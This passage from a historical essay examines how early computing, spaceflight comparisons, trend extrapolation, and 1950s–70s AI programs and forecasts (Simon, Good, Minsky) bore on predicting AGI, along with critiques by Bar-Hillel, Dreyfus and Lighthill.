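# What early computing progress could tell us about when general AI would arrive

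## Early computing, flight and spaceflight, and how a trend is extrapolated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. People have predicted its arrival since the 1940s, when the first electronic digital computers ran. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, her notes on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the early predictions were often too optimistic.

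The optimists had some grounds for confidence. Computers were improving quickly, and within about a decade of the first machine there were programs that proved theorems and played board games. Spaceflight, another young technology of the period, went from the first satellite to a Moon landing in twelve years. Expecting something similar of computing was not absurd, but whether it was reasonable depends on how much we can infer from fast early progress about a goal nobody has reached.

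### The first computers

In June 1943 the US Army's ballistics laboratory contracted with John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert, at the University of Pennsylvania, for a machine to calculate the paths of artillery shells. They finished ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer) in November 1945 and showed it to the public the following February. According to Communications of the ACM's *ENIAC Turns 75*, it cost $487,000, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and took 200 microseconds to add two numbers, or 5,000 additions a second. The Computer History Museum, in *What Happened on February 14th*, says it was 1,000 times faster than its contemporaries.

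ENIAC's weakness was the time it took to set up a new problem. Operators had to reconfigure its circuitry, which could take days. The historian Thomas Haigh told Communications of the ACM that the machine finished its work very quickly and spent most of its time waiting for people.

The remedy was to keep the program in the same electronic memory as the numbers, so that changing the program only meant changing the memory's contents. Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn built a small machine that worked this way, nicknamed the Baby, at the University of Manchester. On 21 June 1948 it ran its first program, which searched for the highest factor of a number. Within days the team tried the program on 2^18 (262,144) and, according to the University of Manchester's *The Baby*, had the right answer in 52 minutes, after about 2.1 million instructions. That is fewer than 700 instructions a second, well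 below ENIAC's rate of addition. The Baby led within a few years to the Ferranti Mark 1, the first general-purpose computer on the commercial market, even though a chart of raw speed would have shown it as a step backwards.

Artificial intelligence became a field in the summer of 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Its organisers were John McCarthy, a Dartmouth mathematician, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they proposed a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected one summer's work to produce "a significant advance" on one or more of a list of problems that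 included using language, forming abstractions and building machines that improve themselves. The phrase's reputation for overconfidence is somewhat unfair. Grace observes that a significant advance can still be very small, and that the four did not promise to solve anything.

### From Kitty Hawk to the Moon

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first powered, heavier-than-air flight at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. According to the National Park Service's *Kitty Hawk to Tranquility Base*, people landed on the Moon sixty-six years later, and Neil Armstrong took a piece of cloth and wood from the Wrights' aircraft with him.

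Spaceflight began much later, on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on a rocket its engineers had developed as an intercontinental missile. When the United States first tried to follow that December, its rocket rose about four feet and exploded on the pad, according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, but a second American team succeeded at the end of January 1958. Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space on 12 April 1961, in a flight that lasted 108 minutes (NASA's *Yuri Gagarin*, 2018). Six weeks later President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a crew on the Moon and returning it to Earth, which NASA's *Apollo 11 Mission Overview* lists as that mission's primary objective. Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, with 30 seconds of fuel left according to NASA's *July 20, 1969*.

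| Starting point | Date | Time to the Moon landing |
|---|---|---|
| First powered flight (the Wright brothers) | 17 December 1903 | about 66 years |
| First satellite (Sputnik) | 4 October 1957 | about 12 years |
| First human in space (Gagarin) | 12 April 1961 | about 8 years |

People who say it took "a decade" to reach the Moon are rounding one of the two shorter intervals, not the time from the first aeroplane to the Moon landing. PBS NewsHour, for instance, called the race that began with Sputnik a "decade-long contest".

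The choice of starting point changes the time to the Moon landing eightfold, and this difference carries over to any comparison with computing. Suppose the gap between ENIAC's completion in 1945 and AGI had matched the gap between one of these three events and the Moon landing. AGI would have arrived in 1953 using the gap from Gagarin's flight, 1957 using the gap from Sputnik, and 2011 using the gap from Kitty Hawk. All three dates passed without it. Even in 1945, nobody could have told from dates alone whether ENIAC was comparable to Sputnik, the Wright Flyer, or something earlier than either.

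### Extrapolating a trend

Borrowing an interval from another technology is a crude way to forecast. The more usual method is trend extrapolation: the forecaster picks a quantity that people have measured for some time, assumes that it will keep changing as it has so far, and works out when it will reach a given level. If the quantity grows at a steady percentage rate, a single number describes its growth, the doubling time, which is how long it takes to double. After *t* years,

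level = present level × 2^(t / doubling time)

Call the level at which the technology achieves the goal the requirement. Putting the requirement on the left-hand side and solving for *t* gives

**years left = log2(requirement / present level) × doubling time**

The base-2 logarithm of the goal divided by the current level is the number of doublings still needed. If a quantity doubles every two years, a goal 1,000 times the current level is about 20 years away, because ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024. A goal one million times the current level needs about twenty doublings, or 40 years.

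The forecast is fairly insensitive to errors in the distance, meaning the gap between the present level and the requirement. With this doubling time, a forecaster who puts the requirement too low by a factor of 1,000 will be wrong by only 20 years. But the range of possible dates is still wide if the requirement is almost entirely unknown. If it could lie anywhere between a thousand and a trillion times the present level, the same trend allows any date from 20 to 80 years ahead. An error in the doubling time scales the whole forecast. At three years per doubling, the 20 and 40 years become 30 and 60.

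Past measurements give the doubling time, and the latest one gives the present level, but they don't show what level is required. A smooth curve of computer speeds from 1945 to 1965 is equally compatible with AGI needing the computers of 1970 or those of 2070. The requirement has to come from another source, as it did for reaching the Moon, when engineers could calculate from physics how fast a rocket had to go.

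A short record can also give a badly wrong doubling time. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, and Sputnik 2, which the Soviet Union launched thirty days later, weighed 1,121. Extrapolating from those two launches gives a doubling time of under twelve days and a satellite of a million pounds before the end of February 1958. But the same type of rocket carried both satellites. According to NASA, the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had built the first one small and simple because a more complex satellite was behind schedule. Much of the apparent growth was probably lifting power that the first launch had left unused.

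The kind of quantity the forecaster picks also matters. An input trend tracks what goes into a technology, such as computing power or money. A capability trend tracks what the technology can do, as scored by some test. The same number can be either, depending on the goal. For an army that wanted artillery tables, ENIAC's speed of 5,000 additions a second was close to a measure of capability. For someone who wants a thinking machine, that speed is an input, and the forecast needs a further assumption about how much thinking a given amount of arithmetic makes possible. McCarthy and colleagues allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but held that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". In their opinion, people did not know how to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.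 If they were right, even a perfect forecast of computer speeds would not have given a date for AGI.

Capability trends measure something closer to general AI, but they depend on the test. Computers became very good at board games, which had seemed to require high intelligence. Recognising everyday objects turned out to be much harder to program, though people do it without effort. Grace lists this reversal among the main lessons of the field's history up to 2014. Improving chess results were therefore a poor guide to progress on the abilities that lagged behind.

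### What would count as AGI

To say what a goal requires, people need to be able to recognise when they have reached it. Kennedy's goal met that condition because there was little room to dispute whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. AGI is a much vaguer goal. Defining it by what a machine can do avoids some old disputes, such as whether the machine is conscious or works the way a brain does, but the definition is still quite vague. Many writers use "human-level AI" for roughly the same idea, and Grace has listed the ways in which that phrase is ambiguous.

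The date of general AI depends partly on cost, because the term can mean a machine that does what a person does at any price, or one that does it for what a person would charge. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. That is 200,000 times the cost of a worker on $50,000. If the machine's running cost halved every two years, it would take another 35 years to become competitive, so two forecasters who agreed on every technical fact could still give dates 35 years apart. The real gap may well be smaller. AI Impacts noted that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human does, but also that an early system might be far slower than a person, and concluded that the length of the delay was hard to infer.

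It is also unclear which tasks count and how well a machine must do them. Grace asks whether it must be able to do anything a person can earn money for, anything people are good for, or only mental tasks, and if only mental tasks, whether daydreaming is one of them. AI Impacts gives the example of machines that replace every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If this falls short of human level, machines could take over all human work without ever reaching human level. If it counts, the line is hard to draw, because buyers already prefer the output of many quite ordinary machines to what a person could make.

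It is also unclear whether human-level AI must match an average person, a leading expert in each field, or the combined abilities of many people. Counting displaced workers doesn't help, because almost everyone once worked in farming and, as Grace remarks, farm machinery might already be human-level AI by that measure.

A machine's skills also don't all arrive together. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that if skills develop at different rates, a machine that has every human skill will be far better than people at many of them. Arithmetic is the obvious example, since ENIAC was already far better at it than people in 1945. On a strict reading, then, human-level AI arrives only when machines gain the last human skill. Much of what people expect from such a machine, such as its effect on jobs, could happen before that.

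In the 2016 and 2022 surveys that AI Impacts describes, researchers tried to define the idea precisely by asking experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it, and to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. This standard is stricter than AGI because it covers physical as well as intellectual work and requires machines to cost less than workers.

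People have drawn four conclusions from the early record of computing. Some of AI's founders expected AGI within a few decades because programs could already prove theorems and play games. Critics replied that early successes did not show how far off AGI still was. Other forecasters focused more on hardware than on programs, and argued that the growth of computing power relative to the human brain determines when AGI will arrive. Still others were confident that AGI would come but denied that anyone could predict when.

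## The view that early programs justified expecting AGI within decades

Early AI optimists based their forecasts on programs that did things people had thought required a mind. Between 1956 and 1961, computers proved theorems in logic and geometry, solved university calculus problems and played checkers better than the man who had programmed them. The optimists believed these tasks drew on the same mental processes as the rest of human thought. If so, the remaining work was to extend methods that already worked, and a few decades seemed enough time.

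### What the programs did

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had the Logic Theorist working by 1956. They gave it theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backward from each theorem, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem from which it would follow and then trying to prove whatever was still missing. It chose what to try using rules of thumb, known as heuristics. A computer could in principle find a proof by listing every consequence of the axioms until the theorem turned up, but the number of consequences grows far too fast for that to be practical. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof of one of them, theorem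 2.85.

Most of the Logic Theorist's fourteen failures came when it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to find one proof and stopped without proving another theorem after 23. Its programmers knew of one theorem it could not prove, but from these results it was reasonable to expect that a larger computer would prove most of the others.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which had about 20,000 instructions and ran on an IBM 704 computer, proved its first theorem in the spring of 1959 and went on to problems from high-school textbooks and examinations. It also worked backwards from the goal, but it used a diagram to avoid useless searches. If a statement that would have helped the proof was false in the diagram, the program dropped it. Its best-known result was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Schoolchildren usually learn to prove this by drawing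 a line down the middle of the triangle, but the program's proof didn't need one. Pappus of Alexandria had found the same proof around AD 300, though one reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed it for 2,000 years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) pointed out the error in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*.

James Slagle's program SAINT, which he wrote at MIT in 1961, solved first-year calculus integration problems. Integration is harder to mechanise than most school mathematics because the student has to guess which transformation will make a difficult expression easy. SAINT first checked whether the problem matched a standard form. If it did not, the program listed several transformations, estimated how hard each resulting problem would be, and worked on the easiest. Slagle gave it 86 problems, 54 of them from MIT final exams, and it solved 84.

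The most impressive program to many people was the checkers player that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM, because it improved with practice. Checkers is too big to solve by trying everything on such a machine. Exploring every path through the game would take about 10^40 choices of move, which Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), reckoned at 10^21 centuries even for a machine making three choices every billionth of a second. His program looked ahead at least three moves, and up to twenty when pieces were about to change hands. It gave each position it reached a score and then worked back to the present, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum:

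score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each *f* was a feature of the position and each *w* was the weight the program gave it. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, without saying which mattered or whether they were good or bad, and the program used 16 at a time. To learn the weights, it compared its score for an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from a later one. If the later score was higher, the program had undervalued the earlier position, so it raised the weights of the features that had counted in its favour and lowered the others. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha kept adjusting its weights during a game, while Beta's stayed fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights.

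Samuel's checkers program went from extremely poor to somewhat above-average play in a first series of 28 games. He reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. This was a good answer to Ada Lovelace's objection, made in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's planned computer, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

### From games and proofs to thought in general

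None of these programs was anything like an AGI, so to base a forecast on them, the optimists needed a reason to think that success in checkers or logic would carry over to everything else people do with their minds.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found one reason for this view in a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck. They recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 60s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The researchers thought chess was as good a place as any to isolate those principles, which they could then apply elsewhere. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that, in hindsight, somebody should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Muehlhauser adds that some researchers expected to learn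 how the human mind works within years.

The assumption had some experimental support. Around 1959 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that kept its method separate from its knowledge of any particular subject. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If something blocked that operation, removing the block became a new goal. It solved the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat, and other puzzles of similar difficulty. Newell and Simon compared the program's steps with those of a person thinking aloud while solving a problem, and found that they matched to some extent. In 1961 they concluded, in words that Dreyfus quotes, that the program was "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking.

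Another argument came from the theory of computing. Turing (1950) had explained that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can mimic any machine that moves through a series of distinct states. Anyone who thought of the brain as roughly this kind of machine could conclude that AGI required only bigger computers and the right program, not a new invention. This argument leaves open how long it would take to write that program.

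### The forecasts

Turing made the earliest of the well-known forecasts, before any of these programs existed. It concerned the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This is a much lower standard than AGI, because a machine could meet it without being able to do most intellectual work.

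Turing's fifty years had a calculation to go with it. He estimated that the brain stores between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, and guessed that the game would need no more than 10^9. A store of 10^7 was already practicable, so he did not expect the hardware to be the difficulty. He himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would write

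60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

which is the whole store. This is a real estimate of a distance, and few later forecasters offered one. But it assumes that the programmers already know what to write. On the same arithmetic, six hundred people could have finished in five years, which nobody would have believed. Turing himself wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it like a child.

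Simon's forecast came on 14 November 1957, almost six weeks after Sputnik, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon gave the talk, but Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, describe its content as their joint work. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces long extracts. Simon told his audience that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he did make four predictions for the next ten years:

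- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Simon said he was not trying to shock anyone, if that were even possible in an age of nuclear fission and "prospective interplanetary travel". He was commenting on how hard it was to surprise his listeners, who had seen two satellites launched in the previous six weeks, and he did not argue that computing would advance as fast as rocketry. Astronauts reached the Moon within twelve years of his remark, but nobody has yet travelled to another planet.

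Simon had limited evidence for his conclusions. Besides the Logic Theorist, he could point to a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that composed music in the style of Palestrina, and one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". A few others could play chess at a basic level. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". A year later, he, Newell and Shaw wrote more boldly that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the extra problem-solving power they needed.

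IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years later than predicted and after forty years in which computers had become vastly more powerful. No computer had proved an important new theorem by the predicted date of 1967 either. In 1976 a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem, but only by checking 1,476 cases to which mathematicians had already reduced the problem.

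I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former codebreaker, forecast AI more often than anyone else in this period, and Muehlhauser traced four of his dates to their sources. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, if people built one within a hundred years at all, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby but spent only a million of them on human forms, so most of the difficulty must lie in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from the lizard to the baby would then be a matter of more money, and getting from the baby to Isaac Newton would take only a small percentage more. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine",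 one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more probably than not exist before the century ended. By 1970 his date for it was 1994, give or take ten years.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A good player of the imitation game | About 2000 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer chess champion and three other achievements | By 1967 |
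| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 |
| Good | 1962 | A machine able to take on the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 |
| Minsky | 1967 | A substantial solution to the problem of AI | Within a generation |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

Good's middle estimate was 1979 when he wrote in 1959, and 1994 when he wrote in 1970. The two forecasts describe slightly different machines, but he thought the goal was 24 years away in 1970 and only 20 years away in 1959, even though programs had improved. His lizard argument also shows how much freedom forecasters had in deciding how far away the goal was. He measured difficulty by how long evolution took, then treated everything after the lizard as a question of expense, and no program of the time could confirm or refute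 either step.

Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He made a firmer prediction in 1967. After listing what machines could already do, which included playing games, learning to play them, handling abstract mathematics and dealing with ordinary language, he said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

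### Two famous quotations, and what other researchers thought

Writers who want to show how wrong the founders were often quote two other forecasts, and Muehlhauser found problems with both.

In 1960 Simon said that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". He added in the same passage that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unprogrammed problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. This reservation is weaker than it looks, because comparative advantage is about relative cost. A machine that could do every job might still leave some of them to people because it was more useful elsewhere. Simon was still predicting AGI for about 1980 if the term means a machine that can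 do the work at any price, but not if the machine must do it as cheaply as a person.

The other quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, in which Brad Darrach quotes Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being will exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". The rest of the article gives little reason to trust Darrach over Minsky. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that a robot at Stanford could travel about the Moon for months collecting rocks, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's 1967 forecast is authentic, but it allowed "a generation", which is a much safer prediction than eight years.

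Simon, Good and Minsky may not have been typical. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only five that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971, and most early publications in the field give no date at all. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. The first known survey dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence:

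| Expected wait | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares total 101 per cent because of rounding.) A majority expected human-level machines by 2022, but the largest single group expected them later, and only about a quarter gave a date as early as the best-known forecasts. The survey did not measure how confident people were. It also came at the end of the optimistic period, so opinion ten years earlier may have been more hopeful.

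### Whether the inference was reasonable

Much of the evidence at the time favoured the optimists. In about six years, programs had gone from nothing to attempting university examination problems, and better hardware was only part of the reason. Minsky said in 1961 that the IBM 704 was solving problems an order of magnitude harder than it had two or three years before, so people were learning to get more out of the same machine. Many failures seemed to come from shortages of time and memory, which engineers were reducing. There was also little research yet showing how badly experts do at long-range forecasting.

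The weak point was the step from these tasks to all others, and the researchers' own work showed signs of this. Samuel chose checkers because its rules are definite and known and its goal is clear, and he noted that many economically important problems are not like that. He also distinguished two ways to make a machine learn. The first, a network that started with random connections, might lead to a general-purpose learner, but he thought it had "a long way to go". His checkers program, the best learning program of the 1950s, used the second, which he considered less general. This method worked immediately but needed reprogramming for every new application.

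The Logic Theorist's success was also less informative than it seemed. Its creators valued it because it searched somewhat as a person does. In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for a different computer, the IBM 704, that applied a fixed mechanical procedure with no heuristics. It proved all 52 of the theorems in under five minutes, according to Dreyfus, and more than 200 in about 37 minutes, most of which went on reading and printing. If a method unlike human thought could prove them all, proving them was poor evidence that anyone had found the principles of human thought. Chess also turned out not to require a humanlike method. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess, so general intelligence would not have followed even if a program had become champion by the date Simon predicted.

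Some experts were already doubtful. In a 1961 discussion, Claude Shannon, another of the Dartmouth organisers, agreed that a computer could in principle imitate the brain, but only given an exact, detailed description of the brain, which nobody could provide. He called the results so far a qualified success, said that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult for computers, and suspected that these would need a different type of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At the 1961 discussion, John McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, that his picture of computing was static and almost completely false. Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether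 he would live that long, but neither of them had an answer based on the programs' results.

Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have shared the optimism of people like Simon and Minsky after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have come closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially once Dreyfus had published his criticisms in 1965. He admits that he can't read the old arguments without knowing how things turned out, but Shannon and Pierce reached their views without hindsight. It seems that someone in 1960 could reasonably have given AGI by 2000 a substantial chance, but that the evidence did not justify being convinced of it, as Minsky was.

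In the optimists' defence, nobody had yet run into most of the obstacles. Shannon could say which abilities looked hard, but he could not show that the existing methods would stall, and a method about to stall can look much like one that will keep improving. Samuel's checkers program is the best-documented case. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey had not yet won the state title, and he lost from a drawn position through an elementary mistake. He won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported that the program had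 greatly improved but still could not outplay the masters.

Samuel later replaced the weighted sum with a more elaborate way of scoring positions, and he expected longer training to make it far better. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he wrote that these hopes "were never realized". The new scheme showed real promise until players well below master strength found that they could steer the program into positions it handled very badly. The original scheme had learned quickly and then levelled off, because of limits that "only slowly became apparent" even to Samuel. No program won the human world title at checkers until 1994.

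## The view that early success says nothing about the distance left

Samuel's checkers program improved quickly and then levelled off, and its early results didn't show where it would stop. By 1960 some critics saw the same weakness in the optimists' forecasts generally. They argued that when a program manages a small part of a task, we still know little about how long the rest will take. The Israeli philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating an early success as evidence that the final goal is within reach.

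### Bar-Hillel and machine translation

When the first conference on machine translation met at MIT in June 1952, Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the subject. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full-time, and annual spending had risen from about $10,000 to about $3 million. After visiting almost all the major American groups, Bar-Hillel reviewed the field's achievements in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960).

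Bar-Hillel agreed that machine translation researchers had made considerable progress. Their programs turned Russian, German or French into rough English that an expert reader could often use, and many researchers felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel called this an illusion. He said the researchers had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed".

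A count of solved problems can be a misleading guide to how much time is left. Suppose good translation requires solving 100 problems, and a team solves the first 90 in less than two years, at a rate of one a week. At the same pace, the team would need only ten more weeks. But if each of the last ten problems takes five years, it will need another fifty years.

Bar-Hillel thought this pattern was common. He argued that getting from not doing something at all to doing it badly usually takes much less than getting from doing it badly to doing it well. He also doubted that AI had always got as far as doing something badly. In the late 1950s McCarthy proposed a program that would use common sense to plan everyday actions, such as getting to the airport. Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", in comments reprinted in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations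 of Research Activities)* (2012). He thought the gap between McCarthy's programme and even McCarthy's one simple example was so enormous that he was not persuaded anyone had taken the first step towards closing it.

### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

Dreyfus extended the criticism to all of AI in 1965. He found the same pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving and translation. Pattern recognition, by contrast, had been hard from the start. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player at chess on a reduced, six-by-six board. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote, machines seemed to have improved only in that they could play on a full-sized board, and they still played poorly. A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. That same year Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, said that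 hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

Two of the field's supporters, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Hubert Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first person to climb a tree had made real progress towards a flight to the Moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes a version by his brother Stuart, an engineer, in which a monkey climbs the tree. She also quotes Hubert's later definition of the fallacy as the belief that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress.

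A man climbing a tree to reach the Moon does get closer to it, and a graph of his height would show steady progress. But he can't climb past the top of the tree, and the graph wouldn't show how high that is.

Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) gave a more detailed example. Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT, written at MIT, solved algebra problems stated in ordinary English. It split each sentence at words such as "times" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknowns, and tried to form equations it could solve. Bobrow called it a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. But the program relied on every sentence in an algebra problem describing an equation, which removes most of the ambiguity that makes English hard for a machine. It read "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". The method could not handle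 sentences outside algebra, so improving it would not have led to a program that understood English.

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus did not set out their shared argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. The successes so far are on easy cases, which researchers either chose for that reason or naturally solved first.
2. Nobody has an account of the remaining obstacles and how hard they are.
3. The successes therefore give no estimate of the distance to the goal.

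The second premise matters most. Every project begins with its easier parts, and this doesn't harm a forecast if the forecasters know what the harder parts are. The optimists were extrapolating from a rate of progress without knowing how much progress general AI required. Even the rate was unreliable, because it came from the easy cases.

### The combinatorial explosion

Many of the early programs ran into the same obstacle. They worked by search: they considered each possible step, then each step that could follow it, and so on. If every position allows *b* moves, the number of lines of play *n* moves deep is

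**b × b × … × b = b^n**

A chess position allows about 35 legal moves on average, and a checkers position about 7. Counting one player's turn as one move, the numbers grow like this:

| Moves ahead | Lines of play in checkers | Lines of play in chess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 1.5 million |
| 6 | about 118,000 | 1.8 billion |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 2.3 trillion |

This growth, known as the combinatorial explosion, explains how a method could look promising and then stall. A computer of the 1950s could look a few moves ahead, which was enough to play legal chess and sometimes beat a beginner. But each further move multiplied the work by 35, so searching one move deeper in the same time required just over five doublings of computer speed. If speed doubled every two years, exponential growth in computing power would let the program look only about one move further ahead every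 ten years.

The obvious remedy is to ignore unpromising moves, but then the program needs a way to recognise them. Newell had once suggested that a chess program should consider sacrificing its queen every so often. Dreyfus pointed out that it should do so only when a sacrifice might be relevant, and wrote that no rule anyone had found could identify those occasions without either missing good moves or letting the search explode again. In a 1961 paper that Dreyfus quotes, Minsky had himself noted the general problem that methods which worked well on easy problems "did not extend smoothly to the difficult ones".

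The explosion was less of a barrier in chess than it seemed. Alpha-beta pruning skips any line that cannot affect the choice of move because the opponent already has a good enough reply, and it gives the same answer as the full search. In the best case, where the program happens to look at the strongest moves first, it reduces the number of lines searched when looking eight moves ahead from 2.3 trillion to about 3 million. A forecast of when computers would play well, calculated from the table above, would therefore have been much too late.

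### Two official reviews

Governments that paid for the research eventually asked what it had produced. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported on machine translation, mainly of Russian documents for American officials and scientists. The committee found "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. By then, according to Dreyfus, American agencies had spent about $16 million on the research in ten years.

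Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for a personal view of AI. He based *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill 1972), which the Council published in 1973, on two months of reading and talking to researchers. He reported that most people in the field were disappointed with what it had achieved in twenty-five years, and he singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointment. In theorem proving, the explosion had quickly cancelled out the gains from faster computers.

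Lighthill found that programs succeeded when programmers built in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject. The best chess programs played like a good county club player in England, but he gave most of the credit to the people who had designed the formula for scoring positions. The general-purpose program that AI researchers wanted seemed "as remote as ever". But some respected scientists had written to him that human-level general intelligence was possible in the 1980s, or that machines might surpass people by 2000.

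Lighthill was right to doubt those dates. He reported a widespread view that highly general systems able to learn from a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century, and none appeared in that time. He was less reliable about particular tasks. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques. Without an account of the remaining obstacles, a sceptic could not tell which were small any better than an optimist could.

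### Papert's reply

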